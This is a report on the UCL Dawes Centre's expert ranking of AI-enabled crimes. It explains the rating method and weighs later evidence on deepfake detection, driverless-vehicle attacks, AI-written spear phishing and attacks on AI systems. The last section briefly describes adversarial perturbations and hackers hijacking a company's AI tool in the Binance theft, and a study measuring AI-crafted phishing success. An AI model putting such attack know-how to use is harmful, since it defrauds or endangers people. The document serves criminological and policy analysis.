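# The UCL Dawes Centre ranking of AI-enabled crimes: results and reasons

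## How the crimes were rated and ranked

The UCL Dawes Centre ranking is an expert assessment of the crimes that artificial intelligence (AI) might enable or make worse. It sorts them into tiers of high, medium and low concern. Deepfakes came first. These are audio, video or images that AI has made or altered to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Forgery, the sale of AI-made art or music under a false name, came last.

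The ratings come from a two-day workshop in February 2019, which Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues organised with the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London (UCL). According to Greatrix, in *AI enabled future crime*, the centre aims to identify how technological, social or environmental change might create new opportunities for crime. The workshop's 31 participants looked up to 15 years ahead, to 2034. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) reported the results in the journal Crime Science.

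The table lists the crimes in the order in which the authors describe them. Within a tier, that order is not a ranking.

| Tier | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio/video impersonation (deepfakes); driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing (fraudulent messages that AI fits to each recipient); disrupting AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-authored fake news |
| Medium | Military robots; snake oil (selling bogus AI services); data poisoning (corrupting the data from which an AI system learns); learning-based cyberattacks; autonomous attack drones; online eviction (cutting people off from essential online services); tricking face recognition; market bombing (trading in order to damage a competitor, currency or economy) |
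| Low | Bias exploitation (gaming search or recommendation algorithms); burglar bots (small robots that enter a home to steal keys or open doors); evading AI detection; AI-authored fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forgery |

### The delegates and the list of crimes

The organisers invited people for their interest and expertise in the subject. Fourteen were academics in security and crime science, computer science or public policy, from UCL, Bristol and Sheffield. Seven came from the private sector, including the technology companies iProov and Synerise and the British Retail Consortium, a trade body. The other ten worked in defence, policing or government, including at the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. Most delegates were based in the UK, though three from the private sector came from Poland. The ranking therefore largely reflects the views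 of people in the UK whose institutions study crime, police it or sell protection against it.

The organisers supplied most of the candidate crimes. Before the workshop, they collected examples from academic papers and the news, as well as from fiction and popular culture, which they treated as a sign of current anxieties. Some examples involved criminals defeating an AI system, such as by breaking into a device protected by face recognition. Others involved criminals using AI, for instance to blackmail someone with a deepfake. The organisers also gathered cases of AI preventing crime, such as software that spots fraudulent trades. They defined "crime" broadly and assumed that laws could adapt, so a threat did not have to be illegal in 2019 to be included.

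After an introductory session, the workshop covered four themes: patterns and predictions; fake content; snooping, biometrics and beating AI; and autonomous vehicles, robots and software. In each session, the organisers first briefed the delegates on the technology and the crimes it might enable. The delegates then rated those crimes and any others they thought of. The briefings gave people from very different fields a common starting point.

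### The four dimensions

Delegates rated each crime on four dimensions:

- Harm is the damage to victims or society. Financial loss counts, and so do terror and lost trust in public institutions.
- Criminal profit is how far the crime achieves the criminal's aim, whether that is money, terror or a ruined reputation.
- Achievability is how feasible the crime is, given the technology, data and engineering it needs. A need for very expensive hardware or classified information would pull the rating down.
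- Difficulty of defeat is how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. A crime that a company such as Google could quietly block would rate low. One that required every computer user in the world to own a biometric scanner would rate high.

The authors call the last dimension "defeatability", which is easy to misread, since a high rating means that the crime is hard to stop.

Delegates had to rate the four dimensions separately because a crime might be easy to commit but earn little, or be hard to stop but also hard to carry out. When rating harm, they were told to assume that the crime had succeeded. Otherwise, they might have given an unlikely crime a lower harm rating, which would have counted its low achievability against it twice.

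Rating harm and profit separately can reveal differences that a single question about "seriousness" would hide. In a later study, *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime*, Trozze, Kamps and colleagues (2022) asked experts to assess cryptocurrency frauds on nearly the same dimensions. The experts rated pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters talk up an asset's price and then sell, among the most profitable and feasible threats, but also as the least harmful type of fraud.

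### Sorting the crimes

The delegates worked in six groups of four to six people, each with a mix of academic, government and industry backgrounds. They used a simplified form of q-sorting, a technique in which people rank items by placing them in a grid with few places at the extremes and many in the middle.

Each group had four grids, one for each dimension. A grid contained 16 squares in seven columns, with heights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each crime had a sticky note with a short label, such as "AI snake oil". Groups placed a note further right if they judged the crime more harmful, more profitable, easier to commit or harder to stop, depending on the grid. The grids started empty, and groups could move earlier notes as new crimes came up.

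Participants have to decide between crimes at the ends of the grid, since only one crime can occupy the rightmost square. They have far fewer decisions to make in the middle, where four crimes can share a column without being ranked against each other. The authors preferred this to ranking every crime in a line because it is quicker and requires fewer unreliable comparisons between middling crimes.

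Positions on such a grid are relative. Apine and Stojanovic (2024), in *Is the coastal future green, grey or hybrid?*, used q-sorting to study opinions on flood defences. They point out that a negative value does not necessarily mean that a participant disagrees with a statement, only that they agree with other statements more. Similarly, a crime in the leftmost column for harm is rated less harmful than those in columns further right, but it could still be very harmful. A crime's height within a column has no meaning.

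Apine and Stojanovic also had 31 participants, but each person sorted the statements alone, and the researchers then looked for clusters of people who thought alike. At the workshop, each group discussed the crimes and agreed on a joint placement. The workshop therefore produced at most six judgements of a crime's harm from its 31 participants, and the grids did not record disagreement within a group.

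### From the grids to a severity score

After the workshop, the authors scored the columns from −3 on the left to +3 on the right. They merged crimes they considered similar enough, such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", and averaged the scores across groups. They then standardised the averages within each dimension by subtracting the mean for all the crimes and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A harm rating of 0 is therefore average for the list, and a rating of +1.2 is 1.2 standard deviations above average.

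The grid's sixteen squares could not hold every crime on the final list. If the groups kept to the grid, no group placed all of the crimes, and some of the averages are based on fewer than six ratings.

To combine the four ratings, the authors calculated a severity score for each crime:

severity = min[achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + criminal profit]

The first sum represents how likely it is that criminals could carry out the crime successfully, and the second represents its negative impact. Taking the smaller of the two means that a crime scores well only if both sums are high, so extreme harm cannot make up for a very low chance of success.

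Two crimes with invented ratings show the effect:

| | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat | First sum | Harm | Criminal profit | Second sum | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime A (invented) | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Crime B (invented) | −1.1 | +0.3 | −0.8 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −0.8 |

Crime A's four ratings add up to 2.1 and Crime B's to 1.9, so their totals are only 0.2 apart, while their severity scores are 1.6 apart. Crime B would do far more damage, but it is hard to carry out, and the formula ranks it by that weakness. Someone who worries most about rare disasters could reasonably prefer to rank crimes by the total.

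Multiplying likelihood by impact, as many risk assessments do, would not have worked here because standardised ratings can be negative, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. An unlikely and fairly harmless crime, with sums of −1 and −1, would have scored +1, higher than Crime A's actual severity score.

Within each pair, however, a high rating can partly offset a low one. Delegates were not persuaded that evading AI detection was achievable, for example, but they thought it would be difficult to defeat if anyone managed it. The pairing is also open to argument. Criminal profit counts toward a crime's impact, but it is also a motive, which makes the crime more likely. Moving profit to the other sum would change some scores.

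### Levels, tiers and the number of crimes

To avoid spurious precision, the authors sorted the crimes into eight levels instead of ranking them by every small difference in score. They again placed few crimes at the extremes and more in the middle. They describe deepfakes, which scored highly on all four dimensions, as the greatest concern and forgery as the least.

Argentum IT's *Comparing the Relative Danger of AI-Aided Crimes*, a blog post from a technology vendor, describes the published results for the levels in between. According to the post, the levels hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 crimes from top to bottom, and crimes on the same level rank equally. By its account, tailored phishing and driverless vehicles share the second level, and the other three high-tier crimes share the third. A vendor's blog is not strong evidence, but the numbers fit the study's division into six high, eight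 medium and six low.

Some accounts of the ranking leave out these ties. Mind Matters' *20 Ways AI Enables Criminals* (2023) numbers the crimes from 1 to 20, with military robots at 7 and learning-based cyberattacks at 10. If Argentum IT's description is right, those two crimes tied.

The number of crimes is uncertain. Caldwell and colleagues give it as 18 in their abstract and in their account of the analysis, but then describe 20. Greatrix, who worked in a UCL policy unit, counts 20, as does ZDNet's *Evil AI*, although its "complete ranking" omits bias exploitation and so has only 19 entries. *2035's biggest A.I. threat is already here* (Wells, 2020) and VICE's *Experts Ranked AI-Enabled Future Crimes, From the Most Threatening to the Least* (2020) both report 18. The VICE article also wrongly includes military robots among the top threats.

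The authors do not explain the discrepancy, and they entered "Not applicable" under the availability of data, so readers have no published grids to check. The discrepancy matters somewhat for the arithmetic, because the mean and spread in each dimension depend on which crimes are included. For a list of the crimes, 20 is the better figure, since the authors describe that many and place them in tiers.

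### Where intervention might work best

The severity score identifies the crimes that deserve the most concern, which are not necessarily those where prevention would achieve the most. Developing countermeasures was not a goal of the workshop, but the authors suggest using the ratings for that purpose by charting how harmful each crime is against how hard it is to defeat.

Caldwell and colleagues put difficulty of defeat on the vertical axis and harm on the horizontal axis, although their caption calls the horizontal axis "harmfulness or profitability". Most of the crimes of highest concern are in the upper right, where crimes are both very harmful and hard to defeat. Crimes in the lower left are relatively harmless and easier to defeat. The authors see the most promise in the lower right, where crimes are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat, because money spent there should prevent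 a lot of harm. The same money might do little against a crime that nobody knows how to stop.

Judging by the paper's written descriptions of the ratings, driverless vehicles used as weapons and autonomous attack drones belong in this promising area. Delegates considered both very harmful but thought physical barriers could often protect against them.

This is a sensible first filter, but it leaves out two things a budget holder would need to know. The chart doesn't show achievability, so a crime can look like a good target for spending even if criminals are unlikely to manage it. It also doesn't show how much protection already exists. Delegates expected driverless attacks to be easy to defeat partly because cities already use barriers and traffic restrictions against ordinary vehicles. In places that have these measures, further spending may add little.

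### Limits of the method

The ranking doesn't measure how bad any of the crimes would be in absolute terms. Some crime has to fill the top square, whether the crimes on the list are all catastrophic or all minor. MIT's *Delphi findings* reports a more recent expert survey on AI risks that instead rated severity on a scale from 1 to 5, with a fixed meaning for each level. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, level 5 includes more than a million deaths. Ratings of that kind can show that every risk on a list is minor, or that every one is grave. Caldwell and colleagues claim only that their ranking offers a worthwhile perspective on the relative severity of plausible threats.

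The authors also acknowledge that the crimes were difficult to compare because they varied greatly in scale and specificity. Audio/video impersonation covers everything from defrauding elderly parents to faking a politician's speech, while burglar bots are one kind of machine used for one kind of break-in. The authors say the coarse columns of the q-sort reduced the problem to some extent. The columns do help with close calls, because delegates don't have to make fine distinctions. But they don't remove the advantage a broad category gets from including more ways to do harm.

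The dimensions were imprecise too. Harm and profit mean different things for a terrorist attack and for embezzlement, and the authors accept that the two cannot really be measured on the same scale. They also had no firm basis for weighting the dimensions. They describe their approach as "only broadly indicative", which is a good reason to trust the gap between the high and low tiers more than any boundary between neighbouring levels.

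With only six groups, there was too little data to analyse disagreement in detail. The authors used simple averages and reported the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the groups' ratings, as a rough guide to consistency. For the later cryptocurrency exercise, a chart in *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime* also plots the certainty of the judgments alongside the ratings, which helps to distinguish a confident "average" rating from an uncertain one.

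The reported reasons for the ratings are less reliable than the ratings themselves, because nobody kept a systematic record of the discussions. The authors' explanations of why a crime placed high or low rely on the organising team's impressions of what delegates thought, and others in the room might have remembered the arguments differently.

Current events also influenced the results. The authors mention anxieties about electoral interference, disinformation and the erosion of liberal democratic norms. They concede that some of these may prove "transient or parochial", but argue that AI was developing in this political environment and that future crimes would grow out of it. During the workshop, news broke of an AI text generator whose creators thought it might be too dangerous to release, and the authors say the story underlined how achievable AI-authored fake news was.

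## Why deepfake impersonation came first

The delegates gave three main examples of audio/video impersonation. A fraudster could pose as someone's child on a video call and ask an elderly parent for money. A caller with a faked voice could request access to a secure system. A faked video could show a public figure speaking or behaving disgracefully, to manipulate public support. The ranking has separate entries for AI-written fake news and for large-scale blackmail, which can involve fabricated images. It has no entry for sexual deepfakes.

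Of the crime's four high ratings, the one for criminal profit was the least high.

### The authors' argument

Caldwell and colleagues give five connected reasons for concern:

1. People tend to believe what they see and hear, and audio and video evidence often carries legal force.
2. AI could already produce convincing impersonations that followed a fixed script, and the authors expected interactive ones to follow.
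3. Software could detect some fakes, but this might not remain possible in the longer term. Fakes can also spread by many routes that nobody controls.
4. Changes in public behaviour might therefore be the only effective defence.
5. Those changes could do harm of their own. If people distrust recordings in general, it becomes easier to dismiss genuine evidence, which damages criminal investigations and public institutions.

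On this account, the public's best protection is to distrust recordings, and that distrust is also one of the crime's harms. This would help explain why deepfakes rated as both so harmful and so hard to defeat.

### How well people spot fakes

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people, then played short clips to 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard two clips at a time and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so listeners weren't answering "same person" regardless of what they heard.

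The remaining listeners knew that some clips were AI-generated and tried to pick them out. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. All the speakers were strangers to them, so the study didn't test whether a parent would recognise a clone of their own child. Knowing the child's voice might help, but panic and a bad phone line would make the clone harder to detect.

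For video, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. They watched silent five-second clips of a person speaking and could replay each one up to ten times. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips, but only 52.6% of the fakes from seven recent video generators. On two other collections, made up mainly of face swaps and animated faces, they caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes.

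Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as near chance, which slightly understates how well their volunteers did. People labelled 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they were about twice as likely to suspect a fake as a real clip. But when one generator built its videos from a frame of real footage, people labelled only 25.2% of them fake, almost the same rate as for real clips.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, also found that participants could tell real from artificial faces and voices significantly better than chance. That is still a low standard for someone deciding whether to send money. Experiments may also overstate this ability, because participants usually know that they are looking for fakes, while the target of a scam call gets no warning. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*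 (2026) reports that prior information about possible fakes affects how well people recognise them.

The first premise needs a qualification, because people don't judge recordings only by how they look and sound. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a deepfake in a tweet about Sudan. Distrust of the source was a theme in 37% of the comments, while only 10.3% raised the use of AI. Another 16.4% accepted the footage but disputed the accompanying story, often in line with the commenter's politics. The audience for a political fake is therefore already inclined to believe or reject it, whereas the victim of a fake call already trusts the daughter or manager who seems to be calling.

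### Live impersonation and the $25 million video call

Interactive fakes have followed scripted ones, as expected. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), consumer hardware can now clone a voice in real time, and current tools can animate a face from a single image.

The best-known fraud of this kind hit the engineering firm Arup in January 2024. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, describes how a finance employee authorised a $25 million transfer after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. The case shows that fake colleagues can deceive a professional at work, but not necessarily that they can hold a conversation, since prepared footage may be enough if the victim mostly listens.

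There is little research on live fakes. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested checks meant to expose face swaps during a video session, but it covered only six people and two face-swap tools. Most of the larger studies use recorded clips, and it isn't obvious whether live fakes are easier or harder to detect. A live fake has to respond to questions without long delays, which gives it more chances to fail. But the target can't replay the call, and a good fraudster will rush them.

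### Whether software can do better

Software is clearly better than people at telling real recorded speech from fake. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether clips were real or fake. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. People were right 68.7% of the time, and the researchers' own detector 94.5%. The detector's accuracy dropped to about 84% on two newer families of speech generator, one of which people also found especially hard.

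Results for video are much worse. Researchers usually measure detectors by AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on a benchmark of face swaps and animated faces, but between 44% and 70% on the videos from recent generators.

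Those are laboratory fakes. For *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues collected 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media as political content and that fact-checkers or journalists had verified as real or fake. The best academic or government detector reached an AUC of about 75% on the images and 74% on the videos, where 50% is no better than chance. Paid tools generally did better than free ones but also performed poorly. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents a competing detector, summarises an earlier test on fakes from social media in which open-source tools lost about half their AUC and no commercial tool reached 90% accuracy.

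Despite these failures, detection is not yet the lost cause the authors feared it might become. Shykula and colleagues retrained one of the better detectors on videos from a single recent generator, and its average AUC rose from 76% to 82%. It reached at least 93% on three commercial generators that weren't in its training data. Much of the original failure therefore came from outdated training data. But retraining on a different generator barely changed the average, and retraining on another lowered it. Defenders can catch up, but they can't count on last year's detector working on this year's fakes. In forensic work, where experts compare a criminal's recorded voice with a suspect's, *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (2025) describes reliable detection as largely unresolved for the same reason.

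The paper's point about uncontrolled routes looks stronger than its point about detection. A good detector doesn't help if nobody runs it on the fake, and many fakes travel by phone call or encrypted message. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection tools analyse a recording afterwards, and that monitoring every phone and video call would raise privacy concerns.

Researchers have also studied fake videos of public figures more than fakes in live calls. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a particular threat, 71% dealt with videos of public figures, and none focused mainly on live calls. Raza's search covered security conferences thinly, so it may have missed some papers on live calls, but the imbalance is large.

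Labelling content at its source has similar gaps. Developers can embed a watermark, a machine-readable signal that identifies a file as AI-generated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that skilled users can remove watermarks, especially when they can download and modify the model. Cameras and recorders could instead digitally sign authentic recordings, but this would help a newsroom or a court more than a grandparent who answers a call from an impersonator.

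### Changes in public behaviour

A defence that depends on people learning to spot fakes has poor prospects. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that participants identified from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Practice helped only a little in the listening game, even though it revealed the answer after every clip. Players got 67.0% of their first five clips right, compared with 71.0% for those who had played more than 15 rounds.

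But people can change their behaviour by checking the request instead of trying to judge the recording. A parent can hang up and ring the child's usual number. A company can require a second person to confirm any large transfer through a separate channel. These checks don't depend on anyone noticing a strange voice or a badly rendered face, so they should keep working as fakes improve. They also avoid some of the harm the authors worried about, since an employee who always confirms payments doesn't have to distrust every video.

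The claim that behaviour may be the *only* effective defence is too strong. The workshop counted making a crime unprofitable as a way of defeating it, and banks and police can do that by stopping or recovering payments after the deception has worked. Those measures don't help against a fake made to ruin a reputation, which may do its damage within hours. For fraud alone, the delegates may have overestimated how hard the crime is to defeat.

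### Dismissing genuine recordings

The authors' fifth concern is usually called the "liar's dividend", a term from legal scholars Chesney and Citron. Once convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court. A commander shown on video giving an unlawful order could say that someone had cloned the audio. Even if the judges don't believe it, the claim can delay the case and force an expensive dispute between experts. This argument is about incentives and includes no count of how often people make such claims.

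The best measurement of growing distrust comes from Müller and Choong, who compared their results with those of a similar 2021 game that had 472 players. Accuracy on fake speech barely changed, falling from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Players in the later study therefore wrongly dismissed more than a third of genuine recordings. The researchers conclude that people have become more sceptical of everything, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

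That reading is only partly convincing, because if people had simply become more suspicious, they should also have caught more of the fakes, and they caught slightly fewer. About half the clips in each game were real, which implies that players labelled roughly 50% of all clips fake in 2021 and 54% in the later study. Players had become modestly more suspicious, but they were also worse at telling real from fake. The researchers' breakdown supports this, since people caught 74.9% of fakes from older types of system but only 65.4% of those from the commercial services and language-model-based systems that now dominate.

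There are other reasons for caution. Players chose to take part, and the two studies took their real recordings from different collections, so some real clips may have sounded odder. More importantly, the game asked people to look for fakes, and someone who calls a real clip fake in a game might not do so when a friend sends a voice message.

There is evidence that false accusations of fakery occur outside the laboratory. The database that Lin and colleagues used includes authentic images that people had alleged were deepfakes. Nobody has established how often such accusations succeed, whether in court or with the public. The reasoning about distrust is sound, and the incentive to call authentic material fake is real, but there is much less measured evidence of this harm than of the fraud.

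### Individuals and institutions

Deepfakes scored lower on profit than on any other criterion, partly because the authors thought that crimes for gain would be easiest against individuals, who have less to steal than institutions. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers online crime reported by the public to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), offers a partial test. In 2025, IC3 received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total reported losses.

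These figures cover every complaint with a reported link to AI, including scams that used only chatbot-written messages. Deepfakes account for an unknown share. The table shows the crime types most relevant to impersonation, with averages calculated from the FBI's figures.

| AI-related complaints, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 |
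| Business email compromise (tricking a company into paying a fraudster) | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| Confidence and romance scams | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 |
| Employment scams | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,000 |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $40,000 |

Investment fraud accounted for most of the reported losses. Scammers may use AI to run thousands of conversations or to fake a celebrity's endorsement. Business email compromise led to far fewer complaints but had the largest average loss in the table. The Arup fraud, which happened in an earlier year, cost almost as much as all the AI-related business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025.

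The delegates may be right that individuals are easier to deceive than companies, but the complaints can't show whether they are, because they don't record failed attempts. The easiest target is also not always the most profitable. A criminal who fails with 50 companies and succeeds with one could still make more money than someone who defrauds grandparents.

The delegates' example of a faked child most closely matches what the FBI calls a distress scam, in which a caller mimics a loved one in trouble. Victims reported just over $5 million in AI-related losses from these scams, less than 1% of the AI total. The example of a faked voice used to get into a secure system is harder to see in financial data. The FBI describes impostors who use faked voices in online job interviews, apparently to get into companies' private networks. The reported losses in the table don't measure that access, which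 is much of the purpose of the crime.

"AI-enabled future crime" also predicted that impersonations aimed at society would have an uncertain effect, and later events largely support this. In January 2024, a robocall in a clone of President Biden's voice told Democratic voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, it reached an estimated tens of thousands of people, and the man who made the audio was paid $150. The consultant behind it was fined $6 million. Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a result in the 2024 elections. The most likely case of real influence was a fake audio recording released just before Slovakia's 2023 election.

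If the delegates did underrate the profit, deepfakes would still rank first after a correction, because a higher profit rating can't lower a crime's severity score.

### Why nobody knows how common the crime is

The FBI's total could understate or overstate AI-enabled crime. Victims can only mention AI if they suspect it, and the FBI says many don't realise how far AI may be involved. Others never report the crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives embarrassment and fear of further harm as reasons why people and institutions stay silent. Victims may also blame AI wrongly, as when a frightened grandparent mistakes a skilled human impersonator for a voice clone. Maras, in *AI crime* (2026), writes only that victims of such calls "claimed" to have heard a loved one's voice.

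The choice of category matters even more. Raza cites the FBI centre for losses to synthetic-media fraud "in the billions", which is hard to reconcile with a total of $893 million for all AI-related complaints. Adding whole categories of crime can bring the total into the billions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the FBI associates cryptocurrency investment fraud with synthetic media, and that type of fraud cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025. Few of those victims mentioned AI, and nobody knows how many of the scams used it.

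Counts from elsewhere have different problems. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, shows a significant rise in incidents involving AI-generated content since 2021. But incident databases collect individual cases, and more attention to deepfakes can increase the number recorded even if the crime hasn't changed. Security companies report large increases, such as a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts against contact centres in a year. Such percentages mean little without the starting numbers, and many of these companies sell protection against the threat.

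Maras says "we don't really know" how pervasive AI crime is. Countries have no shared definitions or categories for it and no standard way to collect the data. Even the United States has no trend to examine, because the FBI didn't record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024. The figures for 2026 will allow a first comparison, although a rise could partly reflect more victims suspecting AI.

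## The other five high-concern crimes

Delegates rated each of the other five crimes in the high tier noticeably lower on at least one dimension, whereas deepfakes scored highly on all four.

### Driverless vehicles as weapons

One of the five crimes is using a self-driving vehicle to ram people or deliver explosives. Terrorists have long done both with ordinary vehicles, and the workshop took place after a series of ramming attacks in cities including Nice, Berlin and Barcelona. In most countries, a car is much easier to get than a gun or a bomb. A driverless car would also remove the need to recruit a driver, so one person could carry out several attacks or coordinate many vehicles at once.

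Delegates rated the crime very harmful, highly achievable, and moderately profitable if terror counts as profit. They rated it relatively easy to defeat because of existing barriers, but its high achievability rating made up for this in the severity score.

That achievability rating is hard to defend. Fully driverless cars weren't available in 2019, and the organisers expected attackers to need more skill and organisation than someone who drives a van into a crowd, because they would have to override the car's safety systems. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) cites a report by the security company F-Secure of "concrete evidence" that ISIS was considering self-driving cars for ramming attacks and as a replacement for suicide bombers, but that doesn't show ISIS was able to carry out such attacks.

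Driverless cars have since become common in some cities. By the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and Baidu ran similar services in China. There appears to be no public record of a terrorist attack using one of these cars as a weapon. This may be partly because the company that owns a robotaxi knows who booked it and where it is, and a passenger can choose the destination but can't drive the car. Criminals may find it easier to misuse driverless cars once they can own one. They could also try to hack into an operator's systems, which might affect many cars, but that would be much harder than the delegates' rating suggests.

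Attackers can also still drive a vehicle themselves, which is simpler. On 1 January 2025, a man drove a rented pickup truck into crowds on Bourbon Street in New Orleans and killed 14 people. The city had removed the street's old bollards and was still installing new ones. The attack fits the delegates' view that barriers matter, but it also shows the limits of calling a crime "easy to defeat", because barriers protect only the places that have working ones.

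The crime's place in the high tier depends heavily on the delegates' achievability rating, which events have not yet supported. If they had rated achievability low, both parts of the likelihood sum would have been low, and the crime would probably have dropped out of the tier.

### Tailored phishing

In a phishing message, a criminal poses as someone the recipient trusts, such as a bank, to get them to reveal a password or install malicious software. In 2019, most phishers sent the same message to huge numbers of people and made money from the few who responded. Some researched a particular person and wrote to them individually, which is known as spear-phishing, but this took too much work to do on a large scale.

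AI can automate tailored phishing by collecting details from social networks, imitating a colleague's style and writing a different message for every target. It can also vary the messages and learn which ones get a response. Delegates rated the crime high for profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. They rated its harm only slightly above average, because the criminal is usually after money.

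Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested the central assumption in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They divided 101 participants into four groups and measured how many people clicked a link in the email they received:

| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
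| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human help | 56% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes an example email from this research. The email compliments the recipient on a recent paper and invites them to join a research project.

With about 25 people per group, the trial was too small to show that AI and human experts are equally good at this, but the gap between generic and tailored emails is too large to attribute to chance. A click doesn't always lead to a stolen password or an emptied account. Still, the trial supports the delegates' rating for achievability, and it used models that are now two years old.

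Criminals are using these methods too. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), an assessment by the EU's police agency, finds that generative AI helps criminal networks outside the EU to personalise their stories and target people in Europe "at high speed and vast scale", for example by impersonating bank helpdesks and police officers. Fraudsters also use voice chatbots to screen potential victims before a human takes over the call. Europol expects AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks on their own, to raise the threat from online fraud to "unprecedented levels". The findings about current fraud draw on reports from police forces, which are better evidence that criminals use AI than of how much more money it makes them.

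The same assessment gives some reason to doubt that tailored phishing is as hard to stop as the delegates thought. Even if AI writes the messages well, criminals still have to deliver them. Many fraudsters rely on SIM boxes, which hold hundreds of SIM cards and can send messages or make calls in bulk. In October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians accused of running about 1,200 of these devices with 40,000 SIM cards. Criminals had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts, and most of the fraud schemes involved phishing. Europol points out that people have to buy and transport the SIM cards, which gives police a physical supply chain to intercept.

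The delegates' harm rating is the weakest of the four because it mainly reflects the money that phishing takes from the recipient. A criminal may instead want an employee's password in order to attack the employer, in which case the harm depends on what the password gives access to.

### Disrupting AI-controlled systems

As organisations hand more work to AI systems, criminals can cause damage by making those systems fail or behave erratically. Delegates imagined attacks that caused power cuts, traffic gridlock or a breakdown in food deliveries.

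People have long sabotaged computers, but AI systems have an additional weakness. An attacker may be able to make one produce a wrong output without changing its code, by feeding it data with small, carefully chosen alterations called adversarial perturbations. The organisers thought these perturbations might affect even very advanced AI. They also noted that organisations often adopt AI for efficiency rather than robustness, and may not recognise that a system has become critical until it fails.

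Delegates gave the crime high ratings for harm, profit and difficulty of defeat. They rated achievability lower because attackers would usually need detailed knowledge of the system, or access to it, and both can be hard to get.

A theft in 2026 offers a partial test of that reasoning. On or about 29 October, hackers stole cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. US authorities put the total at over $6.3 billion and blamed a North Korean hacking group, Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, describes an early investigation into an engineer's compromised laptop.

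Binance later gave a fuller account, which Landymore (2026) covers in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. "Vibe coding" means having AI write software from instructions in ordinary language. By this account, the hackers spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that hijacking the tool was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps didn't require AI.

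The theft only partly fits the delegates' category, because the hackers attacked an AI system to steal money, not to bring the system down. A thief who wants to exploit an AI tool that can act on a company's behalf needs the tool to keep working.

The delegates were right that access was an obstacle in this case, since a group that the FBI links to a government needed months to get past it. But it did not protect one of the richest targets in the industry. Delegates expected the need for inside access to hold back attacks on AI systems, but deceiving employees is one way to get that access, and they considered tailored phishing highly achievable. As criminals get better at phishing, attacks on AI systems should become easier. A single theft can't show how often this will happen, and it is little evidence of whether anyone could use AI systems to black out a city.

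Criminals are likely to have more opportunities. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* warns that widespread consumer use of AI could give them new points of attack. There is also demand for disruption. Europol reports that groups involved in hybrid threats, which mix cyberattacks with other hostile activity, increasingly use criminal networks for disruptive operations.

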